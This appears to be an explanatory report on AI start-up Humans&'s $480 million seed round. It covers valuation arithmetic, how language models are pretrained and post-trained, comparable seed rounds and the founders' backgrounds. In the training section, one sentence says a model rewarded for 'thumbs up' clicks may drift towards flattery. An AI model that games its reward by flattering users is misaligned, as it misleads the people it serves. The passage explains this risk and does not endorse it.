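# Humans&amp;: the $480 million seed round, the founders, and the models the company has built

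## Humans&amp;, seed rounds and model training: the background

Humans&amp; is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Andi Peng, Eric Zelikman, Yuchen He, Georges Harik and Noah Goodman founded it in the autumn of 2025. They came from Anthropic, xAI, Google and Stanford University. The company trains language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and its stated aim is AI that helps groups of people work together instead of taking over their work.

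Humans&amp; officially launched on 20 January 2026, announcing that it had raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion, according to Reuters' *AI startup Humans&amp; raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation* (2026). The backers included the chipmaker Nvidia and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. This was a seed round, normally the smallest of a start-up's funding rounds. Working from the company's announcement, Chowdhry (2026) ranked it among the largest seed rounds the AI industry had seen, in *Humans&amp; Raises $480 Million Seed Funding At $4.48 Billion Valuation*. The company had about 20 AI specialists at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans&amp; raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026).

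Reports differ slightly on when the company began. September 2025 is the date in Particle.news' *Humans&amp; Lands $480 Million Seed at $4.48 Billion Valuation*, a summary by a news aggregator. SiliconANGLE called the company three months old on the day of the announcement, and so did Bowden (2026), in *New AI Startup Humans&amp; Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation*, citing The New York Times. That would put the start in October. Both could be right, since founders often register a company some weeks before anyone begins work. (The $4.8 billion in Bowden's headline looks like a slip: the article itself has $4.48 billion.)

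### Timeline

- September or October 2025: the five founders start Humans&amp;.
- 20 January 2026: the company launches officially and announces the $480 million seed round.
- March 2026: the law firm Goodwin (2026), which advised on the financing, puts the round at "over $500 million" and the valuation at about $4.5 billion.
- 20 October 2026: Humans&amp; releases Ampersand v0.1, a model that it trained on simulated people over simulated months.
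- 22 October 2026: it releases Boba, an assistant for group chats.
- Late October 2026: it releases Ampersand Tutor, a tutoring product.
- About 20 November 2026: it releases Persimmon Pro and Persimmon Ultra, which follow a first version of Persimmon, a model that imitates the people who use an AI system.

### Seed rounds and valuations

A young company without profits usually pays its staff and bills with money from investors, which it raises by creating and selling new shares. It tends to do this every year or two as the cash runs down, and each sale is called a round. The seed round is the first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. Later rounds are called Series A, Series B, and so on. Some founders raise a smaller sum earlier, from friends or from wealthy individuals known as angels, and people use all these terms loosely. A seed round can be any size, but an ordinary one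 raises a few million dollars, enough to pay a handful of people while they find out whether their product works.

The money goes to the company, and the founders keep their shares. Those shares now represent a smaller fraction of the company because there are more shares in total. How much smaller depends on the price of the new shares, which the company and the investors set by agreeing on what the whole company is worth.

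They can state that worth in two ways. The pre-money valuation is the agreed worth of the company before the new money arrives. The post-money valuation is its worth afterwards, with the cash in the bank:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

investors' fraction = new money ÷ post-money valuation

The founders of a hypothetical company hold 8 million shares. Investors put in $2 million, and a newspaper reports that the deal "values the company at $8 million". That phrase could describe two different deals.

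| | $8 million is pre-money | $8 million is post-money |
|---|---|---|
| Worth before the investment | $8 million | $6 million |
| Price of one share | $1.00 | $0.75 |
| New shares for the investors | 2 million | about 2.67 million |
| Worth after the investment | $10 million | $8 million |
| Investors' fraction | 20% | 25% |

The share price in the table is the company's value before the investment divided by the founders' 8 million shares, and the other figures follow from that price. The founders give up a quarter of their company on the second reading, compared with a fifth on the first, for the same amount of cash.

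In the example, investors bought 2 million shares at a dollar each, and the $10 million valuation is that price multiplied by all 10 million shares. Nobody has offered $10 million for the whole company. The calculation also treats every share as equally valuable, which is usually wrong because investors in these rounds mostly get preferred shares. These typically entitle them to their money back before the founders are paid if the company is later sold at a low price.

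### How a developer makes a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text, split into words or parts of words called tokens, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is finished. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random and are adjusted during training.

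The first stage is pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous quantity of text, from web pages, books and computer code among other places, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose the text runs "she put the kettle on the stove" and the model, having seen everything up to the last word, gives "stove" a probability of 0.20. The training program turns this into a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability:

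penalty = −ln(0.20) ≈ 1.61

It then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the penalty, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. If the probability of "stove" rises to 0.25, the penalty falls to about 1.39. One step changes the model very little, but over trillions of tokens the model learns grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help it predict what comes next.

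A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to use. It has learned to predict likely continuations of text, and a question is sometimes followed by another question. If a user asks how to reset a router, the model may respond with five more questions in the style of a help forum.

Post-training is further training that makes this text predictor behave as its developer wants. The model a developer starts from is called the base model, and someone else may have made it. Post-training often begins with imitation, in which the model trains on good replies that people have written or selected, with the same penalty as before. This takes a tiny amount of text compared with pretraining but has a large effect on behaviour. Developers also post-train the same base model more than once. The Chinese company Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as the earlier GLM-5.2. Unsloth's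 *GLM-5.3* (2026), a guide to running the model, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries things, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model towards the attempts that score higher. Unlike imitation, this doesn't need examples to copy.

Arithmetic makes a convenient case. The developer gives the model the problem 17 × 24 and has it write eight separate answers. The answers differ because the computer picks tokens partly by chance. A small program compares each result with the right one, 408, and awards 1 point for a match and 0 for anything else. Say two of the eight are right. The average reward is then 0.25, so each correct answer stands 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The training program changes the weights in proportion to these differences:

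change in weights ∝ sum over the eight answers of (reward − average reward) × (the direction that makes that answer more likely)

The two good answers, with the working that led to them, become more probable, and the six bad ones less so. The developer repeats this over many thousands of problems. Nobody shows the model a method. If one way of setting out the multiplication leads to 408 more often than the others, the model comes to use it more. The formula also explains why the problems have to be of the right difficulty: when all eight answers are wrong, or all eight right, every difference is zero and the weights stay where they are. (Developers use many variants of this recipe, and this is one of the simpler ones.)

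The reward can be any number the developer can compute. Training tries to raise only that number, even when raising it doesn't produce what the developer wants. For example, a model rewarded whenever a user clicks "thumbs up" may drift towards flattery, because users click "thumbs up" on flattering answers.

The gap hardly arises for multiplication, because a correct answer is easy to recognise. Conversation is much harder to score, because no short program can check whether an assistant helped six colleagues settle a budget, and any benefit may show up only weeks later. Developers instead use substitutes such as human ratings, scores from a second language model, or the reactions of simulated users. Humans&amp; used simulated people to train Ampersand.

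### APIs and open weights

Many people use a developer's model through an app. Programmers who want to build the model into their own software use an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another and gets answers back. With a typical language-model API, the customer's program sends text over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back a reply. The customer usually pays by the token. The weights never leave the developer's machines, so the developer can update the model, refuse certain customers or shut the service down.

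A model has open weights when its developer publishes the file of numbers that makes up the model for anyone to download. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an example. Its page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, offers the files and instructions for running them. Z.ai has no practical way to take the model back from people who have downloaded it. They can run it on their own hardware, keep their data there, and train the model further for their own purposes.

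They do need hardware with enough memory. GLM-5.3 has 744 billion parameters, which take up 744 gigabytes when each is stored in eight bits (one byte). Running the model takes more, and Unsloth puts the total at 810 gigabytes, far more than a normal laptop has. Unsloth's smallest version stores the parameters less precisely, so it fits in 223 gigabytes but is less accurate.

A model called "open" may have only its weights published. The developer need not release the training text or code, and can attach conditions to the weights. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which Z.ai named after the model.

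A model can also have both open weights and an API. The GLM-5.3 instructions show how to start a server on one's own computer that accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so software written for OpenAI's models needs little change to work with the downloaded model. For a small company, being able to train the model further matters more, because pretraining a model of this size takes a great deal of computing power and money. A start-up without these resources can download an open-weight model, check that the licence allows its intended use, and go straight to post-training.

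## The January 2026 financing: terms and investors

Humans&amp; was a few months old and had no product on sale when investors paid $480 million for roughly a tenth of it. SV Angel and Georges Harik, one of the company's five founders, led the round. Ron Conway founded SV Angel, a venture capital firm, according to Bridge Middle East's *Humans&amp; Raises $480M Seed Round at $4.48B Valuation*.

Chowdhry reported that the company's announcement named ten other backers: Nvidia, Jeff Bezos, GV, Emerson Collective, Forerunner, S32, DCVC, Human Capital, Felicis and CRV. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI models. GV is the venture capital arm of Google's parent, Alphabet, which has its own language models and now has a stake in a possible competitor. Emerson Collective is Laurene Powell Jobs's investment and philanthropy firm. The last six are venture capital firms.

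Scale Venture Partners also invested. In *Announcing our investment in humans&amp;*, Ramakrishnan (2026) wrote that the firm did so when the founders were "just getting their idea off the ground". He attributed the decision to the founders' research, their experience of releasing widely used models, and the plan to train AI for collaboration. An investor's explanation of its own purchase is weak evidence of whether the price was good. The timing may matter more, because early investors often pay less per share than later ones. Ramakrishnan did not give the amount invested or the price.

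StartupIntros, a database of start-up fundraising, adds 17 individuals, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Yuhuai Wu, and Anne Wojcicki, who co-founded the genetic testing company 23andMe. This list may contain errors, because the same page gives Humans&amp; two rounds totaling $960 million, exactly twice $480 million, and so probably counts one round twice. Some of the names may also represent investments by their firms. Bill Maris, for instance, founded S32, and Huang's entry may refer to Nvidia's investment.

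### $480 million, or more than $500 million

In March Goodwin gave the total as "over $500 million" without explaining why it differed from the January figure. The extra money most likely arrived after the announcement. Eric Zelikman, the chief executive, told Axios (2026) on 22 January that the company would raise more money in the coming weeks. Companies often announce a round when most of the money is in, then keep selling shares at the same price to later investors. SiliconANGLE described the round as closed on 20 January, but a round can have more than one closing.

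Alternatively, Goodwin may have counted some early investment that the announcement left out. Start-ups commonly take money before they have agreed a share price, on a promise that it will turn into shares at the next round. Either way, the gap is at least $20 million, which makes little difference to the arithmetic below.

### What the investors bought

Neither the January reports nor Goodwin's notice labels the valuation as pre-money or post-money. The number itself is a fairly good clue. Take $480 million away from $4.48 billion and exactly $4 billion remains, the kind of round figure on which founders and investors tend to settle. A pre-money valuation of $4.48 billion would be an odd thing to agree on. Goodwin's figures fit too, since $4 billion plus a little over $500 million is about $4.5 billion. (This second clue is weak, because $4.48 billion also rounds to $4.5 billion.)

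If the figure is post-money, the investors' fraction is

$480 million ÷ $4,480 million = 10.7%

and if it is pre-money, the new cash comes on top:

$480 million ÷ ($4,480 million + $480 million) = 9.7%

The investors' return depends on what the company is worth when they can sell their shares. Venture capital funds commonly aim to return about three times the money they raised. For this investment to do that, the company's value would have to triple from $4.48 billion to $13.4 billion, assuming it issues no more shares.

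A laboratory that spends heavily on training will probably sell more shares, though, which will dilute the earlier investors' fraction. Suppose that later rounds dilute it by 20%, so that they keep 80% of what they had. Their 10.7% becomes 8.6%, and the company must be worth more for that smaller slice to reach $1.44 billion, three times what they paid:

required worth = 3 × post-money valuation ÷ (1 − dilution) = 3 × $4.48 billion ÷ 0.8 = $16.8 billion

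| | $4.48 billion is post-money | $4.48 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Worth before the investment | $4.00 billion | $4.48 billion |
| Worth after the investment | $4.48 billion | $4.96 billion |
| Investors' fraction | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| Worth needed for a threefold return, no dilution | $13.4 billion | $14.9 billion |
| Worth needed for a threefold return, 20% dilution | $16.8 billion | $18.6 billion |

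If buyers one day valued Humans&amp; at ten times its annual revenue, it would need revenue of $1.68 billion a year to be worth $16.8 billion. Seven million people paying $20 a month would bring in that much.

The calculation also assumes that the company succeeds. An investor who gives it a 50% chance of success, and expects to lose everything otherwise, needs a sixfold return if it succeeds to average a threefold return. With 20% dilution, the company would have to be worth $33.6 billion.

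Investors who hold preferred shares rarely lose everything in a bad outcome. Under the most common terms, they can take either their original money or their percentage of the sale price. If someone bought Humans&amp; for $1 billion, a 10.7% stake would be worth $107 million, so the investors would take the $480 million instead. The founders and staff, who own nearly nine-tenths of the shares, would divide the remaining $520 million. The investors would get their money back in any sale above $480 million but would profit only above $4.48 billion. Humans&amp; has not published the terms of its shares, so the actual arrangement may differ.

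Some wealthy outsiders may also be able to invest. StartEngine's *INVEST IN SERIES HUMANS&amp;-QP-1* is an offer to "qualified purchasers", which under American law generally means individuals with at least $5 million in investments. They would buy part of a separate company that is to hold an interest in Humans&amp;, rather than shares in Humans&amp; itself. The offer repeats the January valuation as an estimate. It gives no share price, so it is not evidence that the company's value has changed since then.

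### A founder as lead investor

The lead investor in a round usually negotiates the price and main terms with the company, and the other investors decide whether to join on those terms. In an ordinary seed round, the lead is an outsider who wants to pay as little as possible. Harik was on both sides of the deal, because he already owned part of Humans&amp; as a founder and was buying more as an investor.

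It is encouraging that Harik has put in cash he could lose. Founders normally get their first shares for almost nothing, so they can do well even if later investors lose money. But Harik's cash is part of the $480 million, so outsiders contributed less than that, by an amount that is not public.

One might suspect him of wanting a high valuation, to protect the founders' stake. That depends on how much he owned and how much he bought. Call his fraction of the company before the round *f*, and his fraction of the new money *g*. Then

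stake after the round = (*f* × pre-money valuation + *g* × new money) ÷ post-money valuation

If Harik owned 20% of the company before the round and supplied 10% of the $480 million, he would own 18.9% afterward at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion and 18.1% at $2 billion, so the higher valuation would be better for him. If he instead owned 10% and supplied 20%, he would own 11.1% at $4 billion and 11.9% at $2 billion, so the lower valuation would be better. In general, a founder gains from a high valuation when his share of the company before the round (*f*) is larger than the share of the round he supplies (*g*). Neither number is public for Harik.

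The other investors' willingness to pay the price is a better check on it. SV Angel led the round with him, and Nvidia, GV, Bezos and the venture capital firms had no founders' shares to protect, as far as anyone has reported. The eleven investors who accepted the valuation could all have been too optimistic, since the company has no sales and its value is still a guess.

### Computing power and Nvidia's two roles

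According to Particle.news, co-founder Andi Peng told Crunchbase News that most of the money is for compute, the computing power used to train models. That would be more than $240 million, which is plausible because the company has about 20 employees and $480 million is far more than it would need to pay them. If each employee cost $1 million a year, the round would cover the whole staff for 24 years.

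Reinforcement learning is part of the reason the company needs so much money. It can save money on data, as SiliconANGLE pointed out, but it takes a lot of chips because the model attempts every problem repeatedly. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour (real prices vary a lot), $240 million, or half the round, would pay for 80 million hours, enough to run about 9,000 chips continuously for a year.

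Many of those chips are likely to be Nvidia's. Bridge Middle East reported that Humans&amp; plans to work with Nvidia on both hardware and software. Nvidia would then be both a part-owner of the company and its supplier, either directly or through a firm that rents out Nvidia's chips.

Critics of such deals worry that suppliers are financing their own customers. Nvidia invests in a start-up, the start-up spends the money on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the sale as revenue. Demand then looks stronger than it would if customers had to find the money elsewhere. The equipment maker Lucent did something similar around 2000. It lent young telephone companies money to buy its products, and when many of them went bankrupt, it lost both the loans and the customers.

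A supplier can also afford to overpay for shares. Suppose that half of every dollar Nvidia invests comes back as chip sales, and that Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making the chips. It then recovers 35 cents of each dollar invested, so a dollar's worth of shares costs it a net 65 cents. It could therefore accept a valuation that an ordinary venture capital firm would refuse.

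Most of the money in this round probably came from investors with no chips to sell. If Nvidia put in $50 million of the $480 million, and $150 million of the company's spending eventually reached Nvidia, only about $16 million of that would be Nvidia's own money. The rest would be real demand, paid for by other investors. Nvidia also bought shares, whereas Lucent made loans, so Humans&amp; has no debt to Nvidia that could bankrupt it. The amounts are also tiny for Nvidia. Even the entire $480 million would be less than 0.4% of its revenue in the year to January 2025, which was about $130 billion.

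The argument depends on whether Nvidia's money led to spending that would not otherwise have happened. If Humans&amp; could have raised the same dollar from someone else, it would have bought the same chips, so Nvidia gained no extra sales by investing and the 35-cent discount disappears. Zelikman's comments to Axios suggest that it could have, since a company with more funding lined up two days after announcing $480 million was not short of willing investors. The worry therefore gives little reason to doubt this particular price. It is more serious for the AI industry as a whole, where Nvidia has backed many start-ups at once, and a fall in demand would reduce both its sales and the value of its shareholdings.

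The risk for Humans&amp; is that a supplier that is also a shareholder is unlikely to welcome a switch to a rival's chips, though it can offer engineering help and perhaps earlier access to scarce chips. Google also designs AI chips and rents them out, and its parent is an investor through GV, so Humans&amp; has ties to two competing suppliers. It is not publicly known whether Humans&amp; has promised to buy from either.

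### What is not public

Humans&amp; has not said who sits on its board or who controls the votes. Share counts may be a misleading guide to control. Investors with about a tenth of the shares could not outvote the founders if every share carried one vote, but investors in a round like this often negotiate a board seat and the right to block a sale of the company or an issue of new shares. Founders sometimes keep a class of shares with ten votes each. The board matters because it normally appoints the chief executive and can change a company's plans, such as one to help workers instead of replacing them.

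How much each investor contributed, and in what form, is also unknown. Technology companies sometimes pay for part of a stake with computing credits, which a start-up can spend only with them. These credits count towards the total of a round, but the start-up can't use them to pay salaries.

The company has not published its revenue either. It probably had little or none in January, since it was still planning to release its first product in early 2026, and investors had to judge it on the founders and the plan.

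## Other very large first rounds for new AI laboratories

Humans& is one of several young AI laboratories that raised hundreds of millions or billions of dollars before they had anything to sell. Thinking Machines Lab, started by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised the largest known seed round. It raised $2 billion in the summer of 2025, when it was six months old and had no product or revenue, according to Maginative's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2B Seed Round*. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $1 billion the year before.

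Two more companies raised money in the same month as Humans&. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded to connect brains to computers, raised a $252 million seed round. Ricursive Intelligence, which uses AI to design chips, raised a $300 million Series A at a valuation of $4 billion. Both figures come from CryptoRank's *A Growing Share Of Seed And Series A Funding* (2026), a reprint of a Crunchbase News article. Ricursive had raised a $35 million seed round a few months earlier at a valuation of $750 million, according to Riccio's *Emerging Tech Indicator* (2026), a survey by the data firm PitchBook.

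Three bigger seed rounds followed. Advanced Machine Intelligence, Yann LeCun's company in Paris, raised $1.03 billion in March, according to *The Largest Recent Seed Rounds Are All For AI Companies*, a Crunchbase article reprinted by CryptoRank. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April, which AgentScout's *Weekly Funding Roundup* (2026) ranked as Europe's largest seed round ever. On 2 December, Google's former chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced a $1.2 billion round for Discovery Loop, which he and three colleagues had founded in August. His announcement, *Our Seed Round* (2026), gave no valuation.

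| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Product when it raised | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | $1 billion | about $5 billion | None | Raised $2 billion more in 2025; no confirmed product |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Summer 2025 | $2 billion | about $12 billion | None | Has a training platform and an open-weight model; reported to be seeking money at $40 billion |
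| Humans& | January 2026 | $480 million | $4.48 billion | None | Has released Persimmon, Ampersand, Boba and Ampersand Tutor |
| Merge Labs | January 2026 | $252 million | – | None | No confirmed product or later round |
| Ricursive Intelligence (Series A) | January 2026 | $300 million | $4 billion | None | No confirmed product or later round |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | – | None | No confirmed product or later round |
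| Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | None | No new round by 30 November |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Not disclosed | None | 43 staff; has shared early results with a few companies |

The valuations of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines come from press reports at the time. Riccio lists the Humans& valuation as post-money, which confirms the pre-money figure of $4 billion. Ineffable and Safe Superintelligence also had pre-money valuations of $4 billion if their reported figures are post-money. By the same calculation, Unconventional AI, a hardware start-up that raised $475 million at $4.5 billion in December 2025, had a pre-money valuation of just over $4 billion.

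These companies plan to build very different things, so separate estimates of their future profits would be unlikely to produce the same valuation. Investors have probably settled on a going rate for a well-known research team and base each new deal on the last. Thinking Machines is the exception, at about $10 billion before the new investment.

### Was it the second-largest seed round ever?

The Humans& round may have been the second-largest seed round for a new AI laboratory for about two months. On 20 January 2026, its $480 million was far behind Thinking Machines' $2 billion and just ahead of Unconventional AI's $475 million. The company's announcement, as reported by Chowdhry, called it only "one of the largest seed rounds in the AI industry". PYMNTS's *AI Startups Hit Unicorn Status at Seed Stage* described it as one of the largest seed financings ever.

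In the spring of 2026, Crunchbase ranked Humans& second, behind Advanced Machine Intelligence, on a list limited to the previous six months and to companies founded in 2023 or later. Thinking Machines had raised its money too early to qualify, so Humans& would have been third on an all-time list.

By December 2026 the Humans& seed round was the fifth largest at best, behind those of Thinking Machines, Discovery Loop, Ineffable and Advanced Machine Intelligence. It drops to sixth if Safe Superintelligence's first $1 billion counts as a seed round, and databases don't always agree on such labels. Goodwin's higher total for Humans& would not move it up. These rankings go out of date quickly. On 30 November, FundingWatcher's *Seed stage startups list* (2026) still listed Ineffable's seed round as the largest of the past twelve months, and Discovery Loop passed it two days later. Dina's *Former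 DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (2026) reported that another laboratory, Emulate, was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million. If that round has closed, Humans& ranks lower still.

### How much early money goes to huge rounds

Fortune's Garfinkle (2026), in *$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare*, reported on 30 January that over 40% of seed and Series A investment so far that year had gone into rounds of $100 million or more, according to Crunchbase. Fortune's headline instead gives 40% as the share of *rounds*, which is a different claim. If 99 start-ups raised $4 million each and one raised $300 million, the largest round would be 1% of the rounds but 43% of the money.

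The figure also covers less than a month, so a single deal could change it a lot. Crunchbase's article discussed five of these rounds, worth $1.46 billion together, and Humans& accounted for a third of that. If those five had been the only ones, removing Humans& would have cut the share from 40% to 31%. (The full list was longer, so the real effect would be smaller.)

Data over longer periods show the same trend, though less dramatically. Crunchbase counted 27 seed rounds of over $100 million between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and found that rounds of $10 million or more had grown from 2% of seed deals in 2018 to 9%. *More money, fewer startups* (Walker, 2026) uses data from Carta, which keeps shareholder records for start-ups, to show that investment in seed, Series A and Series B companies rose 57% between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the number of rounds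 rose only 2%. The average round therefore grew by roughly half.

Riccio followed the early-stage deals of 15 leading venture firms in 2025 and found that just three companies, each with a $2 billion round, took 18% of the money. Garfinkle felt uneasy about no longer being surprised by any funding number, because it might mean that only a crash could still come as a shock.

### Thinking Machines Lab: a product after a year

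In April 2025, with markets falling and few start-ups being sold or going public, Garfinkle (2025) wrote that raising $2 billion seemed impossible, except perhaps for Murati. She raised it within months, and her company later released Tinker, a platform that lets customers train existing models further for their own purposes.

Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, about a year after its seed round. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. The company trained the model from scratch and published the weights. According to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), the company admitted that Inkling was not the best model available and meant it for firms that want to adapt a model themselves. Thinking Machines can earn money from these firms even though the model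 is free to download, since many of them will lack the hardware to train it and could pay to use Tinker.

Thinking Machines also competes with Humans&, and its seed round was four times as large. Its stated mission is to build AI that "extends human will and judgment", and it has previewed a system that works interactively with people.

In September 2026 Thinking Machines Lab was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion or more, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Dina (2026) noted in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that The Information later put the amount at $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half from Nvidia. At a $40 billion valuation, the seed investors' shares would be worth 3.3 times what they paid, slightly above the usual threefold target.

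That gain is only on paper, and the price is not very independent, because about half the money would come from a chip supplier that can afford to overpay. However, The Information reported that Accel, a venture firm that doesn't sell chips, was in talks to lead the round.

Meanwhile a lot of people have left. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and two others, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went to OpenAI in January 2026. By November a third of the team had gone, as the Russian journalist Стаценко reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. If the seed investors had been paying only for the original team, the company should now be worth less. Investors are instead discussing more than three times the old price, presumably because they now value the model, the platform and the people who stayed. (Or the whole market has simply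 become more generous.)

### Safe Superintelligence: a chief executive who left

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build only a safe AI system far more capable than people, and to sell nothing until they had it. In the spring of 2025, the company raised $2 billion in its second large round at a reported valuation of $32 billion, about six times that of the first round. It had made no sales between the two rounds.

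Gross, the chief executive, left for Meta at the end of June 2025, less than three months after that round, and Sutskever replaced him. According to press reports, Meta had first tried to buy the whole company, but Sutskever turned it down.

Investors count on a larger company buying the team if all else fails, but the founders can refuse to sell, and the buyer can then hire one of them directly. This happened at Safe Superintelligence, which Meta tried to buy within a year of its first round. Meta hired Gross instead, and the investors have no claim on his salary there. The effect of his departure on the value of their shares is unclear because no later round is known to have priced them.

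### Can a laboratory without a product be worth billions?

Defenders of these prices argue first that few people can do the work. Riccio saw the Humans& valuation as a sign that investors pay a premium for research talent. Discovery Loop's 43 staff include three winners of the ACM Prize in Computing, a major award in the field. More than 200 individuals invested in the company alongside the venture firms, including Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, who runs his own laboratory. Hinton and LeCun are better placed than most investors to judge the research, though they may have put in only small amounts.

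Scarcity explains the high price, but it doesn't mean investors will make money. If ten funds compete for one team, the founders can raise the price until most of the expected profit is theirs. The winning fund is also likely to be the one with the most optimistic estimate of the company's value.

Scarce researchers are also the ones competitors try hardest to hire. Founders usually earn their shares over about four years and lose the unearned part if they leave, which gives them a reason to stay. But a competitor can offer enough to make up for the lost shares, and California law generally lets people leave to work for a rival. The two oldest of the eight companies in the table have both lost founders, though the others have had less time to lose any.

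A laboratory also needs computing power long before it has revenue. Sacra's *Investors Underwrite Frontier AI Teams* argues that a round like Thinking Machines' buys researchers, time on chips and useful business partners before the company has a mature product. This is a good explanation for why Humans& raised about $24 million per employee and Discovery Loop about $28 million.

The need for computing power is a weaker explanation for the valuation, which also depends on how much of the company the founders are willing to sell. Humans& raised $480 million for 10.7%. Had it sold 20%, a common fraction in an ordinary seed round, the same cash would have bought the same chips at a valuation of $2.4 billion. The need for computing power can justify the $480 million, but the $2 billion of valuation above that $2.4 billion reflects the founders' bargaining position.

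A laboratory can also raise the money in stages. Ricursive raised $35 million, then another $300 million within a few months at about five times the share price. Investors who waited for the second round paid much more per share, which helps explain why investors rush, but they could see some work before committing the larger sum. The investors in Humans& provided most of the money at once, and would have less say if the early results were poor.

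The fallback is to sell the team to a larger company. The chatbot company Character.AI raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in 2023, in a round that Sacra treats as one of two precedents for the current ones. The next year, Google hired back its founders and licensed its technology, and investors received about two and a half times their money. The Humans& investors bought in at a much higher valuation. To make a profit, they would need a buyer to offer more than $4.48 billion, or $224 million for each of the roughly 20 people who worked there in January. Preferred shares might protect them in a sale at a lower price, but a deal like Google's is not a sale of the company, so their payout would depend on negotiation.

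The strongest objection, to my mind as to many sceptics', is that there are no sales from which to work out a value.

Every company in the table raised its money without a product. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that Discovery Loop's commercial plans remain undefined. Dean said its staff are at least ten times as productive per person as staff elsewhere, but did not explain how the company measured this.

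*A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes another company with nothing to sell, which its backers valued at $6 billion. When a company has no revenue, investors look at what others paid for similar teams, which would explain the cluster of valuations around $4 billion. If the first of those valuations was too high, the later ones based on it are too.

Rising valuations don't settle whether these first rounds were good investments, because other investors set them. Safe Superintelligence's valuation rose sixfold even though the company had no product. Thinking Machines is better evidence because it has a product customers can use, but its revenue is not public and its new valuation was still under negotiation in the autumn. The oldest of these first rounds is only 27 months old, and venture funds often wait ten years for their returns.

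A fund doesn't need every one of these companies to succeed. If it put the same amount into all eight and seven became worthless, the eighth would have to rise 24-fold for the fund to triple its money. If the eighth were Humans&, the company would have to be worth about $108 billion, or more if it issued new shares.

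## The founders, their research and why they left their laboratories

Investors put $480 million into Humans& with little to judge except its people. Of the five founders, only Andi Peng has publicly explained why she left her employer. Georges Harik left Google about twenty years before Humans& was founded, and press reports at the launch still described Noah Goodman as a Stanford professor.

| Founder | Earlier work | Date of leaving | Reason given |
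|---|---|---|---|
| Andi Peng | Trained Claude at Anthropic | Not public; probably autumn 2025 | Anthropic's emphasis on AI that works alone |
| Eric Zelikman | Reasoning research at Stanford; Grok at xAI | September 2025 | None for leaving xAI, though he criticises how the industry trains models |
| Yuchen He | Grok at xAI | Not public | None |
| Georges Harik | Google's seventh employee | Mid-2000s | None connected with Humans& |
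| Noah Goodman | Stanford; Google DeepMind | Not public for DeepMind | None |

### Andi Peng

Peng worked on reinforcement learning and post-training for Anthropic's Claude models from version 3.5 to 4.5, according to *Humans&, a 'human-centric' AI startup founded by Anthropic, xAI, Google alums* (Bellan, 2026). Anthropic released the first 4.5 model at the end of September 2025, so she probably left around then, as Humans& was starting.

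Peng gave her reasons for leaving Anthropic to The New York Times, in *An A.I. Start-Up Says It Wants to Empower Workers, Not Replace Them* (Metz, 2026). At Anthropic, she belonged to a team that tried to keep Claude from lying or harming its users' mental health. According to the article's opening paragraphs, which TelecomLive reprinted, she came to think it was a much larger problem that Anthropic, like many of its competitors, was building technology to replace people at work. *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His Top Priority* (Landymore) quotes more of the interview. Peng said that Anthropic loved to point out that its models had worked on a task by themselves for 8, 24 or 50 hours, but "I think of machines and humans as complementary."

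Peng's description of Anthropic's publicity is fair. The company promoted Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on its ability to keep working on one task for more than 30 hours. It is less clear whether that amounts to a plan to replace workers, since an employee could start the 30-hour job and use the result. Peng was also launching a competitor on the day the article appeared, which gave her a reason to emphasize the contrast.

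Peng's earlier research makes the account more believable, because she was working on cooperation between people and machines before she joined Anthropic. As a doctoral student at MIT, she studied how people can correct robots. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), she and her colleagues showed people a robot's failed attempt at a task, next to a slightly altered scene in which it would have succeeded. For example, the robot might fail to pick up a red mug but succeed with a white one. The person would then tell the robot that colour didn't matter, and it would train on mugs of many colours.

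### Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He

Both worked on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Zelikman left in September 2025, according to the news digest Briefly. He had previously worked at Microsoft and the investment bank Lazard, and was still studying for a doctorate at Stanford, where Goodman advised him. Briefly also reported that he was trying to raise $1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. In January he raised less than half that amount, apparently without lowering the valuation.

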